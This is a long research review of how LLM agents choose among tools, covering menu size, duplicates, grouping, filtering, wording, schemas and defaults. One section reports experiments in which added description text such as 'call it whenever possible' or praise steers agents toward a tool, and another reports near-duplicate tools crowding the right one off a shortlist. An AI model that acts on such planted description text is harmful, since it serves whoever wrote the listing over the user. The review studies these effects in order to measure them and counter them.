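With two options, accuracy was about 85%, and adding 253 labels from the same subject lowered it by only 1.5 points. The probabilities were much less stable. A shift of 1 nat in the log odds moves a probability of 0.70 to either 0.46 or 0.86. On average, unrelated labels also shifted the odds towards the wrong answer, even though together they received only 6.8% of the probability on the longest menus. A developer who sets a probability threshold on a short menu should therefore set it again after adding tools, even if the agent never picks the new ones.

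Options influenced only the question they were listed under. When Rajput and colleagues sent up to 128 unrelated questions in the same call, the average probability of the right label changed by less than 0.001. They used this to test a possible remedy, replacing the menu with one yes/no question per option. An added option then moved the ratio between two answers by less than 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 options, the yes/no method was 69% accurate, compared with 85% for the whole list.

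Blocking attention between Laya's options lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 10 points on clean menus. In both cases the model could no longer compare the options, and its accuracy seems to depend largely on that comparison. Separate scoring had another drawback in Kev-4B. On the closer decisions, its accuracy fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255 when the added labels were unrelated. This was a steeper fall than Jev's, probably because each extra label was another chance for a wrong one to score highest.

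Separate "yes" probabilities also may not add up to 1, which matters if a program treats them as shares. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that when Jev judged three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. A program that samples an action would have to rescale them, and a duplicated tool would then get an extra share, as it does under softmax. Rajput and colleagues suggest using the full list to pick an answer and separate questions to get scores that remain comparable across menus.

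### Copies, paraphrases and sub-cases

An exact copy adds no new choice to the menu, so the original and its copies should share the original's probability. The similarity discount guarantees this if the copies have identical representations and scores and every distinct option falls below the similarity threshold. Ahmmed and Tuhin checked the guarantee in software tests, but their experiments on real models used paraphrases. In a model that reads the whole list, even identical entries can get different scores because of their positions.

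Adding a paraphrase of an option should also leave the option's total probability unchanged, but the model has to recognise that the two wordings mean the same thing. Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original on a quarter of the texts, so it was also responding to the wording. Adding paraphrases can raise the probability of a right option as easily as that of a wrong one. When Ahmmed and Tuhin added five paraphrases of the right option to Laya's menus, the average total probability of that option rose from 0.81 to 0.95, and Laya chose a version of it 98% of the time. A model may therefore look more accurate simply because the right tool appears on the menu several times.

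True sub-cases differ from clones because each covers only part of the original option, so the right way to divide the original's share among them depends on the request. If a user asks the calendar agent to move a meeting to four o'clock, `reschedule_event` should receive nearly all of the share that `update_event` had, and `change_guests` almost none.

Ahmmed and Tuhin tested this by replacing a wrong option with narrower, mutually exclusive ones. In the most finely split menus, accuracy fell from 88% to 77% for Laya and from 96% to 85% for Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD. Paraphrases caused much larger losses, though in menus of nine options rather than eight. The similarity discount made almost no difference, so it did not penalise the narrower options enough to lower accuracy. They did not split the right option into sub-cases, which would have been a harder test of whether the discount can avoid penalising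 the option that fits the request.

Merging options can cause as much trouble as splitting them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B gave "A or B" a lower probability than the sum of their separate probabilities for A and B. The gap was 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen3.8-27B. A program can avoid the problem by asking about A and B separately and adding the answers, provided it knows what each merged option contains. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) compares that method with a trained correction in models that answer questions about images. The trained correction was 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than adding the uncorrected model's answers.

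In a tool menu, a developer can often identify duplicates by looking at what the tools do. *CoCoDA* (2026) describes a system that builds its own tool library and merges two tools only if their inputs and outputs match, their specifications are logically equivalent, and their examples agree wherever they overlap. Under this rule, `remove_event` would merge with `delete_event`, but `reschedule_event` would stay separate from `update_event`. A discount based on similar representations could easily confuse duplicates with tools that only look similar, since "delete an event" and "restore an event" look alike but do opposite things.

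### Agents that reason before choosing

All of these splitting results come from models that score a supplied list in one pass. There seems to be no published test of how a reasoning agent behaves when given the same task with one, two and five copies of a tool. The BiasBusters experiments come close, but they always listed five equivalent tools, so they can't show the effect of adding a sixth.

The closest evidence on language models shows that their preferences depend on which options are present, but it does not isolate the effect of duplicates. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked two older models from the Llama 3 family to rank three answers to a question, then replaced one answer and checked whether the preference between the other two reversed. It did in 7% to 10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last and in 13.5% to 17% when it came first.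 Some reversals could be noise, since the researchers report no comparison with repeated rankings of the same three answers. In Rajput and colleagues' study, the Qwen3.5-4B-Base baseline was more sensitive than Jev, typically shifting by 0.7 to 1.1 nats when one option was added, but it too answered without reasoning.

An agent that reasons should show less crowding, because it can write that `remove_event` and `delete_event` do the same thing, decide that the user wants the events gone, and only then pick a tool. At that point, the number of deletion tools affects which one it calls, not whether it deletes. But duplicates could still affect the reasoning. If a menu has five tools for deleting an event and one for asking the user, the agent may infer that deletion is routine and never consider asking.

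*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that wrong tool choices and wrong arguments are the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. But agents could make these mistakes because they confuse tools that do different things, rather than because they give too much weight to an action that appears several times. A test on the calendar agent would need to compare adding exact copies of the deletion tool with adding the same number of unrelated tools, and count deletion by any tool as one choice.

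### How common duplicates are

The measured rate of duplication among tools depends on whether one compares their code or their descriptions. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 7,508 repositories that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), excluding pairs by the same developer. One similarity measure compared the words in the code, and the other looked for long stretches of matching code. On the first measure, 441 repositories, about 6%, scored 80 or more out of 100 with at least one other repository. On the second, 391 did. The largest group of linked repositories had 38 members.

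High similarity doesn't prove copying, so the researchers inspected samples by hand. They confirmed that 12 of 20 high-scoring pairs on the first measure were clones, as were 17 of 20 on the second. But many clones probably score below 80. Of the 107,481 pairs with word-overlap scores between 40 and 60, the researchers checked 20 and found that 5 were clones. Even the low end of the confidence interval, 11%, would mean nearly 12,000 cloned pairs in that range.

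However, an agent chooses from names and descriptions and doesn't usually see the code. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) collected the descriptions of 2,766 tools from the 195 working servers in a random draw of 400. Only 2.8% closely resembled another description, and every match was within a single server, with none between different authors. Many of the matches were among tools that list, fetch and create the same kind of item, so they didn't duplicate each other's function.

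The two findings are compatible. Developers who copy code may rewrite the descriptions, and Afsar's measure compares words, so it would miss two tools that do the same job but share little vocabulary. A small random sample is also unlikely to include both members of a pair. Afsar drew from 7,258 candidates, so the chance that both members of a given pair were among the 195 working servers was about 1 in 1,400. Even if the candidates had included 700 cloned pairs, the sample would have contained fewer than one pair on average.

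A random sample is also a poor guide to a particular agent's menu, because a retrieval step picks tools whose descriptions match the request. If ten of the thousands of tools in a registry send email, a request to send an email could put all ten on the menu. In adversarial tests, *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) found that groups of near-duplicates could fill the shortlist and push out the tool that suited the task, so the agent often couldn't choose it.

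## Grouping, filtering and the number of options

When near-duplicates crowd the right tool out of a shortlist, the retrieval step determines part of the agent's choice before the agent sees a menu. Other designs that shorten or organise the list can do the same. They differ in who makes this early decision and whether the agent can reverse it.

### Four designs

*Tool groups* bundle related tools under a name. In AgentScope, Alibaba's framework for building agents, a developer can put all the web browsing tools into a group called "browser tools" and switch the whole group on or off. The agent can also switch groups on or off, using a tool called `reset_equipped_tools`. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) justifies the design by citing evidence that agents choose worse when they have too many tools.

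*EvoDS* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a data science system with a *manager*, an agent that delegates to other agents. The manager hands subtasks to five sub-agents, for cleaning data, building features, modelling, visualisation and debugging. No two sub-agents share a tool. The manager's menu lists the sub-agents as if they were tools.

*Retrieval* puts only the tools most relevant to the request on the menu.

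*Filters based on preconditions and effects* use a description of what each tool needs and produces. In the calendar example, `update_event` needs an event identifier, which `search_events` produces. Such a filter would hide `update_event` until the agent has searched.

Groups and managers give a model an extra choice, usually between short labels. Retrieval and filtering normally leave that choice to a program, and the agent may get no record of what the program removed.

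### One cautious tool and three risky ones

Suppose the calendar agent can handle a Friday appointment by calling `ask_user`, `delete_event`, `decline_event` or `overwrite_event`, and is indifferent between them. Given a flat list, it asks the user 25% of the time. If it first chooses between two groups, "check with the user" and "change the calendar", and is also indifferent between those, it asks 50% of the time and calls each of the three risky tools about 17% of the time.

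The probability that an indifferent agent picks the cautious tool depends on how the tools are grouped. If there are G groups and the cautious tool's group contains n tools, an agent that picks a group at random and then a tool within it at random picks the cautious tool with probability 1/(G × n).

| Grouping | Share of `ask_user` |
|---|---|
| Flat list | 25% |
| `ask_user` alone, the other three together | 50% |
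| `ask_user` alone, the other three in two groups | 33% |
| Two groups of two | 25% |
| `ask_user` with two others, the fourth tool alone | 17% |

A developer could therefore triple the rate at which this agent asks, from 17% to 50%, without touching a single tool.

Real agents usually prefer some tools to others, which weakens the effect of grouping. Suppose the logit of `ask_user` is 2 higher than that of each risky tool, and the agent scores a group by its best member. Under softmax, the agent asks 71% of the time from the flat list and 88% from the two groups. With a lead of 4, it asks 95% and 98% of the time. Grouping adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds of asking in both cases, so it changes the probability most when the decision is close, as a tool's position does. A greedy agent would ask every time with either menu.

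The result also depends on how the agent values a group. If it adds up the weights of the tools inside, the risky group has three times the weight of the cautious one, and each tool's share is the same as in the flat list. The nested logit model covers the range between these two rules. When its parameter λ is 0.5, for example, the share of `ask_user` is 37%.

None of these shares is correct for every set of tools. If the three risky tools are copies of one another, the flat list counts one action three times, and grouping corrects the error. If they do different jobs, the group label hides differences that the agent may need to consider. Such groupings affect people's choices, but the arithmetic alone can't show whether they affect language models' choices in the same way.

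### When choosing in two stages helps

Choosing a group first makes each decision smaller but adds a decision that can go wrong. If an agent picks the right group 95% of the time and then the right tool 95% of the time, it succeeds on about 90% of tasks. That is better than choosing from a flat list with 88% accuracy, but worse than doing so with 93% accuracy.

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of the hierarchy. They assume that each tool has a true usefulness between 0 and 1 and that the agent estimates it with a random, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The agent picks the tool with the highest estimate. If the best tool leads every other by at least Δ, the chance that a particular wrong tool overtakes it is at most exp(−Δ²/4σ²). Adding this up over the K − 1 wrong tools on a flat list gives

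P(error) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−Δ²/4σ²)

With N sub-agents, of which the right one has k tools, the bound has a term for each stage:

P(error) ≤ (N − 1) exp(−Δ_M²/4σ_M²) + (k − 1) exp(−Δ_S²/4σ_S²)

Δ_M is the lead of the right sub-agent's best tool over the best tool of any other sub-agent, and Δ_S is that tool's lead over the other tools in its own group. σ_M and σ_S are the errors of the manager and the sub-agent.

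If 20 tools are divided equally among four sub-agents, with every lead equal to 0.3 and every σ equal to 0.06, the flat bound has 19 equal terms and comes to 3.7%. The two-stage bound has seven of these terms, three for the other sub-agents and four for the other tools within one sub-agent, and comes to 1.4%.

This advantage depends on the theorem's assumption that the manager judges whole groups about as accurately as a flat agent judges individual tools. If the manager's σ rises to 0.09, perhaps because the group names are vague, the two-stage bound increases to 19%. The theorem also assumes that the manager's estimate for each group centres on the usefulness of its best tool, so the manager must know roughly what the groups contain. Finally, the theorem assumes that errors are independent, although an agent that misreads one tool's description will probably misread a similar one.

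Even under these assumptions, the hierarchy does not always have the lower error bound. With one cautious tool and three risky ones, the flat bound has three terms. The two-stage bound has only one term if asking, the cautious tool, is the right choice, but 1 + 2 = 3 if a risky tool is. In the latter case, the two bounds are the same when leads and errors are equal, although the theorem describes the hierarchical bound as strictly lower. Both bounds are also only upper limits on the error, so a design with a lower bound can still make more mistakes.

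The formula assumes that the choice of a wrong sub-agent can't be corrected. In the real system, a sub-agent reports its failures to the manager, which can try another sub-agent, and a sub-agent that lacks a suitable tool can write one. This helps after a failed attempt to clean a data set, but not after the wrong sub-agent has deleted an event.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the hierarchy with a flat design, the system's average score on four benchmarks fell from 0.424 to 0.389. Scores fell only 1 to 2 points on the two largest benchmarks, which had 757 tasks combined, and more on the other two, which had 102 and 10 tasks. Yang and colleagues read this as support for the theorem, but the benchmarks scored finished tasks rather than tool choices. The hierarchy also gives each sub-agent its own, shorter context, which could improve scores by itself.

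*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) examines tool choice more directly, comparing selection from a flat list with selection of a tool family first and then a tool within it. In these tests, the second stage always picked the right tool when the first had picked the right family, and the remaining errors occurred at the boundaries between families. Selection from the flat list was already close to fully accurate on well-defined single steps, even with many candidates, so the extra stage had little to improve and added another possible source of error. The paper withdraws its general claim that hierarchical routing helps when there are many tools.

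A hierarchy can help a lot when the flat method is weak. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two simple retrieval programs that each picked 16 tools from a catalogue of 2,048. One ranked all the tools by the words they shared with the request, and its shortlist included every required tool only 19.4% of the time. The other first chose a connector, such as email or accounting, and then ranked that connector's tools. Its shortlist included every required tool 77.8% of the time.

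The agent could not have repaired the remaining failures. Across catalogues of all sizes, about a quarter of the runs ended before the model had made any call, because the shortlist lacked a required tool. A better model could not have helped, since the retrieval programs did not use a model. An agent that could search the catalogue again or reopen a closed group might recover.

### Regrouping the same tools

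The most direct way to study grouping is to keep the underlying actions fixed and change how they are grouped into tools. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, using 168 functions in 12 subject areas. They wrote 31 alternative versions of the tool list and checked that each could perform the same actions and reach the same results. Nine open models then attempted 2,748 tasks with every version.

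Splitting tools into narrower ones did little harm, but merging all the functions of a subject area into one tool, with an argument that selects the function, lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points. For groups of the same size, merging functions with related meanings consistently worked better than merging them at random or deliberately mismatching them, and the difference grew with group size.

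Much of the loss came from how the models wrote their calls. After a merge, several older models kept calling the original functions by name, though these no longer existed as separate tools. When the researchers reran the tests and carried out such calls anyway, success rates rose far more with the fully merged menu than with any other. These models had often chosen the right action and failed only because they didn't use the new format. The two Qwen3.5 models, the newest open models tested, rarely made this mistake and lost less than 7 points from the merge. But when the merged tool also required nested arguments, their success rates fell to between 20% and 25%.

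One version resembled a menu of closed tool groups, in which the agent had to request a group's contents before it could call any tool inside. The small model Qwen3-4B completed 77% of tasks with the original list and 7% with this one. Adding a sentence that explained the procedure raised its completion rate to 52%, so much of the failure came from not following an unfamiliar procedure. Newer models performed much better.

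These experiments show that grouping can change whether an agent completes a task, but not whether it changes which of several suitable actions the agent prefers, because every task had one correct set of actions. Apparently no published experiment has given a reasoning agent the same suitable tools in a flat list and in different groups, then compared how often it chooses each tool. The calendar example suggests how to run one. If grouping has its full effect, the agent should choose `ask_user` about 50%, 25% or 17% of the time, depending on which tools share its group, while an agent with full choice invariance would choose it equally often in every grouping. The tester would have to use ambiguous requests and explain how the groups work, so that formatting mistakes don't look like preferences.

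### A filter that already knows the next step

Filtering tools by their preconditions and effects has produced the largest reported gain from changing a menu. *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested seven models on 30 office tasks, such as finding and updating a calendar event. The full registry held 25, 100 or 250 tools, including near-duplicates, risky tools and tools that would be useful only later. At each step, a filter selected the tools the model saw, and the model called one or stopped.

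| Filter | Tasks completed | Tools shown per step | Wrong-tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all tools) | 32.1% | 125 | 2.78 | 56,062 |
| Five best keyword matches | 22.1% | 4.8 | 2.56 | 3,200 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 22.4% | 9.5 | 2.59 | 5,356 |
| Tools whose preconditions are met | 24.0% | 26.0 | 3.40 | 13,522 |
| Tools on any path to the goal | 24.0% | 26.2 | 3.40 | 13,697 |
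| Causal minimal filter | 85.7% | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1,125 |

The *causal minimal filter* shows an agent only the tools that can run now and whose effects are needed next. If the user wants Friday's interview moved to Monday, the filter shows `search_events`. Once the agent has the event's identifier, the filter shows `update_event` instead.

The filter showed the model an average of 0.99 tools per step, so in most cases it had already made the choice. The model still had to fill in the arguments and stop at the right time. The six methods did not include a program that always called the listed tool, which would have been a useful comparison. The gain of 53.6 points is therefore better evidence for the filter's planning than for the model's ability to choose from a short menu.

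Task completion improved only when the filter used the tools' hand-written preconditions and effects to work out the next step and hid nearly everything else. When a filter used the same information to show tools on any path to the goal, agents completed only 24.0% of tasks, fewer than with no filter. A short menu was not enough by itself either, since showing the five best keyword matches gave the worst result.

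The models differed even when the causal minimal filter left an average of less than one tool on the menu. Three of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, completed every task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2%. Suresh Babu and Iyer attribute the lower scores to errors in selecting tools, which is surprising with so few tools to choose from. Errors in tool arguments or in deciding when to stop may explain some of the lower scores.

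The filter also had advantages that a deployed agent often lacks. All the tool descriptions were correct, the program always knew the exact state of the task, and each task had a formally defined goal. A request such as "Clear my Friday afternoon" has no such goal until someone decides whether to delete the events or move them. A filter that needs a goal would need that decision before the agent saw a menu, and it might then hide `ask_user` as unnecessary. Suresh Babu and Iyer designed the benchmark to allow for missing, incorrect or learned descriptions but did not test them, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain in those cases.

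*The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) offers a partial answer with a method that learns how tools connect. It uses the tools' input and output fields and records of earlier successful tasks to build one menu of 32 tools, which then stays fixed. Emailing a receipt, for example, requires a tool that sends email, but that tool needs the receipt and the customer's address. A search by relevance easily finds the sending tool but may miss the tools that supply its inputs. The method is designed to include the whole chain, and it puts each supplier before the tool that depends on it.

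They tested the menus on 304 ToolBench tasks, with the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the same limit of eight calls.

| Menu of 32 tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original tools, original order | 224 (73.7%) |
| Original tools, learned order | 235 (77.3%) |
| Learned tools, learned order | 273 (89.8%) |

Reordering the original tools added 11 completed tasks, and changing the tools as well added another 38. Some of the second gain may also come from order, since a good order helps more when the required tools are present. Fully separating the two effects would require a fourth menu that lists the new tools in their old order of relevance.

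The improvement came partly from including more of the needed tools. The learned menu contained every tool in the reference solution for 70.4% of tasks, compared with 51.0% for the original 32 tools and 69.1% for an original list of 128. The original menu lacked part of the chain for 27 of the 50 tasks that only the learned menu completed. An agent can't use a missing tool, so these gains are weak evidence about framing. The 11 tasks gained by reordering are closer to an effect of presentation alone, though the order also carried useful information about which tool to call first.

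The size of the advantage depends on which model judges the results. On 50 harder tasks, the learned menu led its best competitor by 16 points according to two older evaluation models, but by 4 points, or two tasks, according to GPT-5.5, which was stricter. The method also needs records of earlier tasks with the particular tool library. Without any, it found complete chains no more often than the original menu, and on an unfamiliar library it improved on ordinary retrieval by less than one point.

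### How many tools to show

A long menu can lower success without leading the agent to a wrong tool. In the main experiment of *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu and colleagues increased the menu from 8 tools to 128 while keeping each task and its required tools the same. Across 21 combinations of model and settings, success fell by 17.5 points when the full menu stayed visible and by 12.3 points when the menu shrank to the relevant tools after the agent's first correct call.

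Most of this loss came from a limit on response length. The test program ended a run if any response reached 1,024 tokens, and with 128 tools some models reached that limit before making a call, often because they used the tokens on reasoning. In the six worst-affected configurations, raising the limit to 16,384 tokens reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. The grader had labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors, although the agent called no tool in any of those runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points even though it almost never reached the limit, so the limit does not explain all of the loss.

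In a separate check, Xu and colleagues ran 12 configurations on 32 scenarios from ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark. They compared showing only the tools that each scenario's author had selected with showing the full set. Showing the full set changed success by −2.9 points (95% confidence interval: −7.0 to 0.5) and added 16,916 tokens per run. The interval includes zero, so the full set may have had no effect on success.

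This result is compatible with the rise from 32.1% to 85.7% because the two benchmarks compare different things. In ToolSandbox, an agent given the selected tools still had to plan the task, whereas the causal minimal filter did most of the planning. The extra tools were also easier to rule out in the experiment with 128 tools, where the request specified which tools applied and the model had instructions to use only exact matches. The office tasks included plausible tools that the model could easily mistake for the right one. Extra tools appear to do more harm when they make the right choice less clear than when they only make the prompt longer.

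Even when extra tools confuse an agent, a shorter list may leave out the one it needs. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measure this trade-off by comparing a shortlist with chance:

bits over random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is how often the shortlist includes the right tool, and P_rand is how often a random list of the same length would. With one right tool among N, a random list of K tools includes it with probability K/N. Doubling the length of the list therefore lowers the score by one bit unless the longer list includes the right tool more often.

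They trained a small program to decide, using this measure, when to stop adding tools for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose exactly one tool from the resulting list. The test used 120 requests and a registry of 370 tools. The last column applies the formula to their results.

| Shortlist | Right tool included | Right choice when included | Right choice overall | Bits over random |
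|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

The model chose more accurately from shorter lists, but the fixed list of five gave the best overall result because it omitted the right tool less often. It beat the adaptive list by only two requests out of 120. The measure ranks the three lists in the opposite order because it gives higher scores to lists that succeed where chance would fail and doesn't count what the agent does next. A developer who wants completed tasks should therefore compare the overall results and the cost of the extra tokens.

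The two middle columns can also mislead when read separately. On the 23 requests where retrieval ranked the right tool between second and fifth, Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time when the adaptive list included the right tool, compared with 60.9% from the list of five. But the adaptive list included the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude was right on about 48% of them overall. Both lists kept the retrieval order, so a wrong tool came first on all of these requests. Some of the errors that Repantis and colleagues attribute to the number of tools may have been caused by the tools' order, and shuffling the lists would show how many.

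## Wording, labels and defaults

Shuffling a menu spreads any advantage of position evenly, but the wording of each tool's name, description and argument schema can still determine which tool an agent calls, even when the tools run the same code. Some of this influence is reasonable, since an agent has little else to judge a tool by, but some of it leads agents to tools that can't do the job.

### One added sentence

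Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took requests from a standard function-calling test. Each request came with the one tool needed to answer it. They added a copy of the tool, changed only the copy's description, and ran every request with the two tools listed in both orders. A tool scored on a request if the model called it with correct arguments and made no incorrect calls to it. Both tools could score on the same request because the models sometimes called both.

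| Text added to one description | GPT-4.1, edited vs original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited vs original |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective tool, and the model should call it whenever possible | 78% vs 11% | 67% vs 9% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 80% vs 19% | 48% vs 27% |
| An example of how to use the tool | 47% vs 42% | 47% vs 29% |
| "Developed by Google." | 67% vs 47% | 37% vs 38% |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 58% vs 45% | 38% vs 38% |

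The first edit combines a claim with an instruction. For GPT-4.1, the edited tool's lead was 4.4 to 1 with the claim alone, 3.0 to 1 with the instruction alone, and 7.5 to 1 with both. Developers often put genuine instructions in tool descriptions, so a model may follow this one without treating the tool as better.

Across ten models, tools with an assertive sentence of this kind scored on 82% of requests, compared with 7% for the unedited tools. Combining several edits did not reliably help. The combined version beat the assertive one when the two competed (38% to 37%), but its lead over the unedited tools was smaller (56% to 18%).

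The edits moved calls from one copy to the other without improving the results. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly on 81% of requests when the descriptions were identical and on 79% after the assertive edit.

### Praise and the limits it hides

Adding a sentence also makes a description longer, and length alone can attract calls. To separate the effect of praise from the effects of length and facts, Wang gave every description the same functional core and enough neutral filler to even out the length. Some descriptions also had praise or a checkable fact, such as a weather forecast's 9 km grid resolution. The praise came in four kinds: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity, endorsements by unnamed experts and promises of delighted users.

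The core experiments cover only two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choosing between two tools. With all four kinds of praise, nano chose the praised tool 44 percentage points more often and mini 43. One superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, about as much as the checkable fact did (28 and 40). In the application areas that Wang had held back from the main analysis, the full set of praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a clear effect there, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points. The results are provisional until independent raters finish checking that the praise contains no factual claims.

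Praise harms the user only when it leads a model to pick a worse tool, so Wang also praised tools that could not do the task. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. But when a tool's numeric limit was too small, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%.

Nano's errors varied a lot by application. For a calendar booking with 40 attendees, nano chose a tool limited to 5 attendees 5% of the time without praise and 35% of the time with it. For a 300 MB file, it chose a tool limited to 5 MB half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. The alternative tool's limit was 2 GB, so nano had to compare different units. Wang suggests that limits are harder to use when they require unit conversion or fall only slightly short of what the task needs, but six applications are too few to establish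 the cause.

Listing the limits in separate fields instead of in prose restored many of the right choices. The table shows how often nano chose the capable tool in the four main applications with numeric limits.

| Format of the listing | No praise | Praise on the inadequate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Without praise, nano could compare the limits almost as well in prose as in fields. The fields helped nano mainly by making praise less effective, and removing the praise as well raised its correct choices to 88%. Fields did not help mini while the praise remained, but removing the praise added 13 points. A registry that added fields but kept the praise would therefore have helped only nano.

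In exploratory trials with five models, labeling an advertised tool "Sponsored" reduced its share more than a warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners. The label lowered the tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four models and by 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. The warning affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the share fell by 12 points.

### Names, descriptions and schemas

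To compare the parts of a tool's listing, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced some of the text with random characters and measured how much each tool's share of selections changed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, moved 45% of choices to a different tool on average. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34%. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the smallest. The averages varied by at most about 8 percentage points between runs, so noise doesn't explain the larger shifts.

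Of the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, the similarity in meaning between a tool's description and the request best predicted the tool's selection share. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation between tools. Promotional wording had little consistent influence, which seems to contradict Wang's results. But this analysis compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways at once, so it can easily miss an effect that a controlled edit reveals.

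Parameters mattered much more in the experiments by Li and colleagues, who compared otherwise identical tools by changing one part of the listing at a time (the server name, tool name, description or schema). They tested five models on five tasks, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Schemas vary widely in practice. Among 367,174 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, the 169 named `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters.

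Changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effects. Among the effects that were distinguishable from zero, the median coefficient was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. If position has no influence, agents choosing between two tools pick the one with an advantage of 3.82 98% of the time, and one with an advantage of 1.48 81% of the time. Agents also tended to choose tools whose descriptions explained the parameters. Of 30 estimates for descriptions, 21 were distinguishable from zero, and all 21 favoured the fuller version.

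Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the explanations of parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id`, agents chose the tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When they renamed it `receiver` instead, agents chose the tool 35% to 51% of the time. Neither name appeared in the requests, so matching words can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the requests supplied an email address.

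The models' choice of tool also depended on how the user wrote the request. When the user gave the owner and repository names separately, all five models preferred a tool with separate `owner` and `repo` fields to one with a single `repository` field. When the user wrote them as one path, the preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. The models appear to use the schema to check whether a tool fits the information they have, which is sensible even though both tools would have worked.

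Familiarity from training can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the listing of one language-identification tool. The tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and to 12.8% by the end, still below the 20% it would have had in an equal split among the five tools. Exposure therefore accounts for part of a model's preferences, and it could also matter when a developer renames actions after fine-tuning an agent on the old names.

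### Preselected options and social cues

Menus can also mark one option as the default or as other people's favourite. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested both on agents that use a web browser through its graphical interface. The 3,600 agents ran on six models, and each bought groceries for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. In every category, the shop preselected one product for some agents and labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction for others. Half the agents in each group had one set of products preselected or labelled and half had the other set, so agents that ignored these marks would have chosen the marked products about 50% of the time.

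| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened the effect of the social cue. Halimeh and colleagues compare this with theories of human judgment in which deliberation overrides automatic responses but gives more weight to reasons. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that customer satisfaction is relevant to which product is better and preselection is not, so an agent that examines the options has little reason to keep the preselected one.

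The averages hide large differences between models. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, no higher than chance, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance of the social cue from 91% to 99%. Setting reasoning aside, defaults influenced the smaller models more, and the social cue influenced the larger ones more. The researchers had not predicted these differences by size and treat them as tentative.

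The wording of a default also matters. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models on two four-player games, with reasoning turned off where possible. In the extraction game, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared pool, and heavy use by the group makes each token worth less. In the contribution game, players lose what they give unless the group reaches a target. The prompt showed a pre-filled number followed by one of four sentences. The table shows the average increase in the probability that a model chose that number, compared with a prompt that had no default.

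| How the prompt described the number | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected; "you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled; "you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default; "select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system; "choose your preferred number" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose any number, yet a single model could respond to them in opposite ways. When the default in the extraction game was 26, a number that no standard strategy recommends, Qwen3.5-9B chose it with probabilities of 0.27, 0.90, 0.00 and 0.90 under the four wordings. A test that uses only one wording can therefore make the same model appear either to ignore defaults or to follow them.

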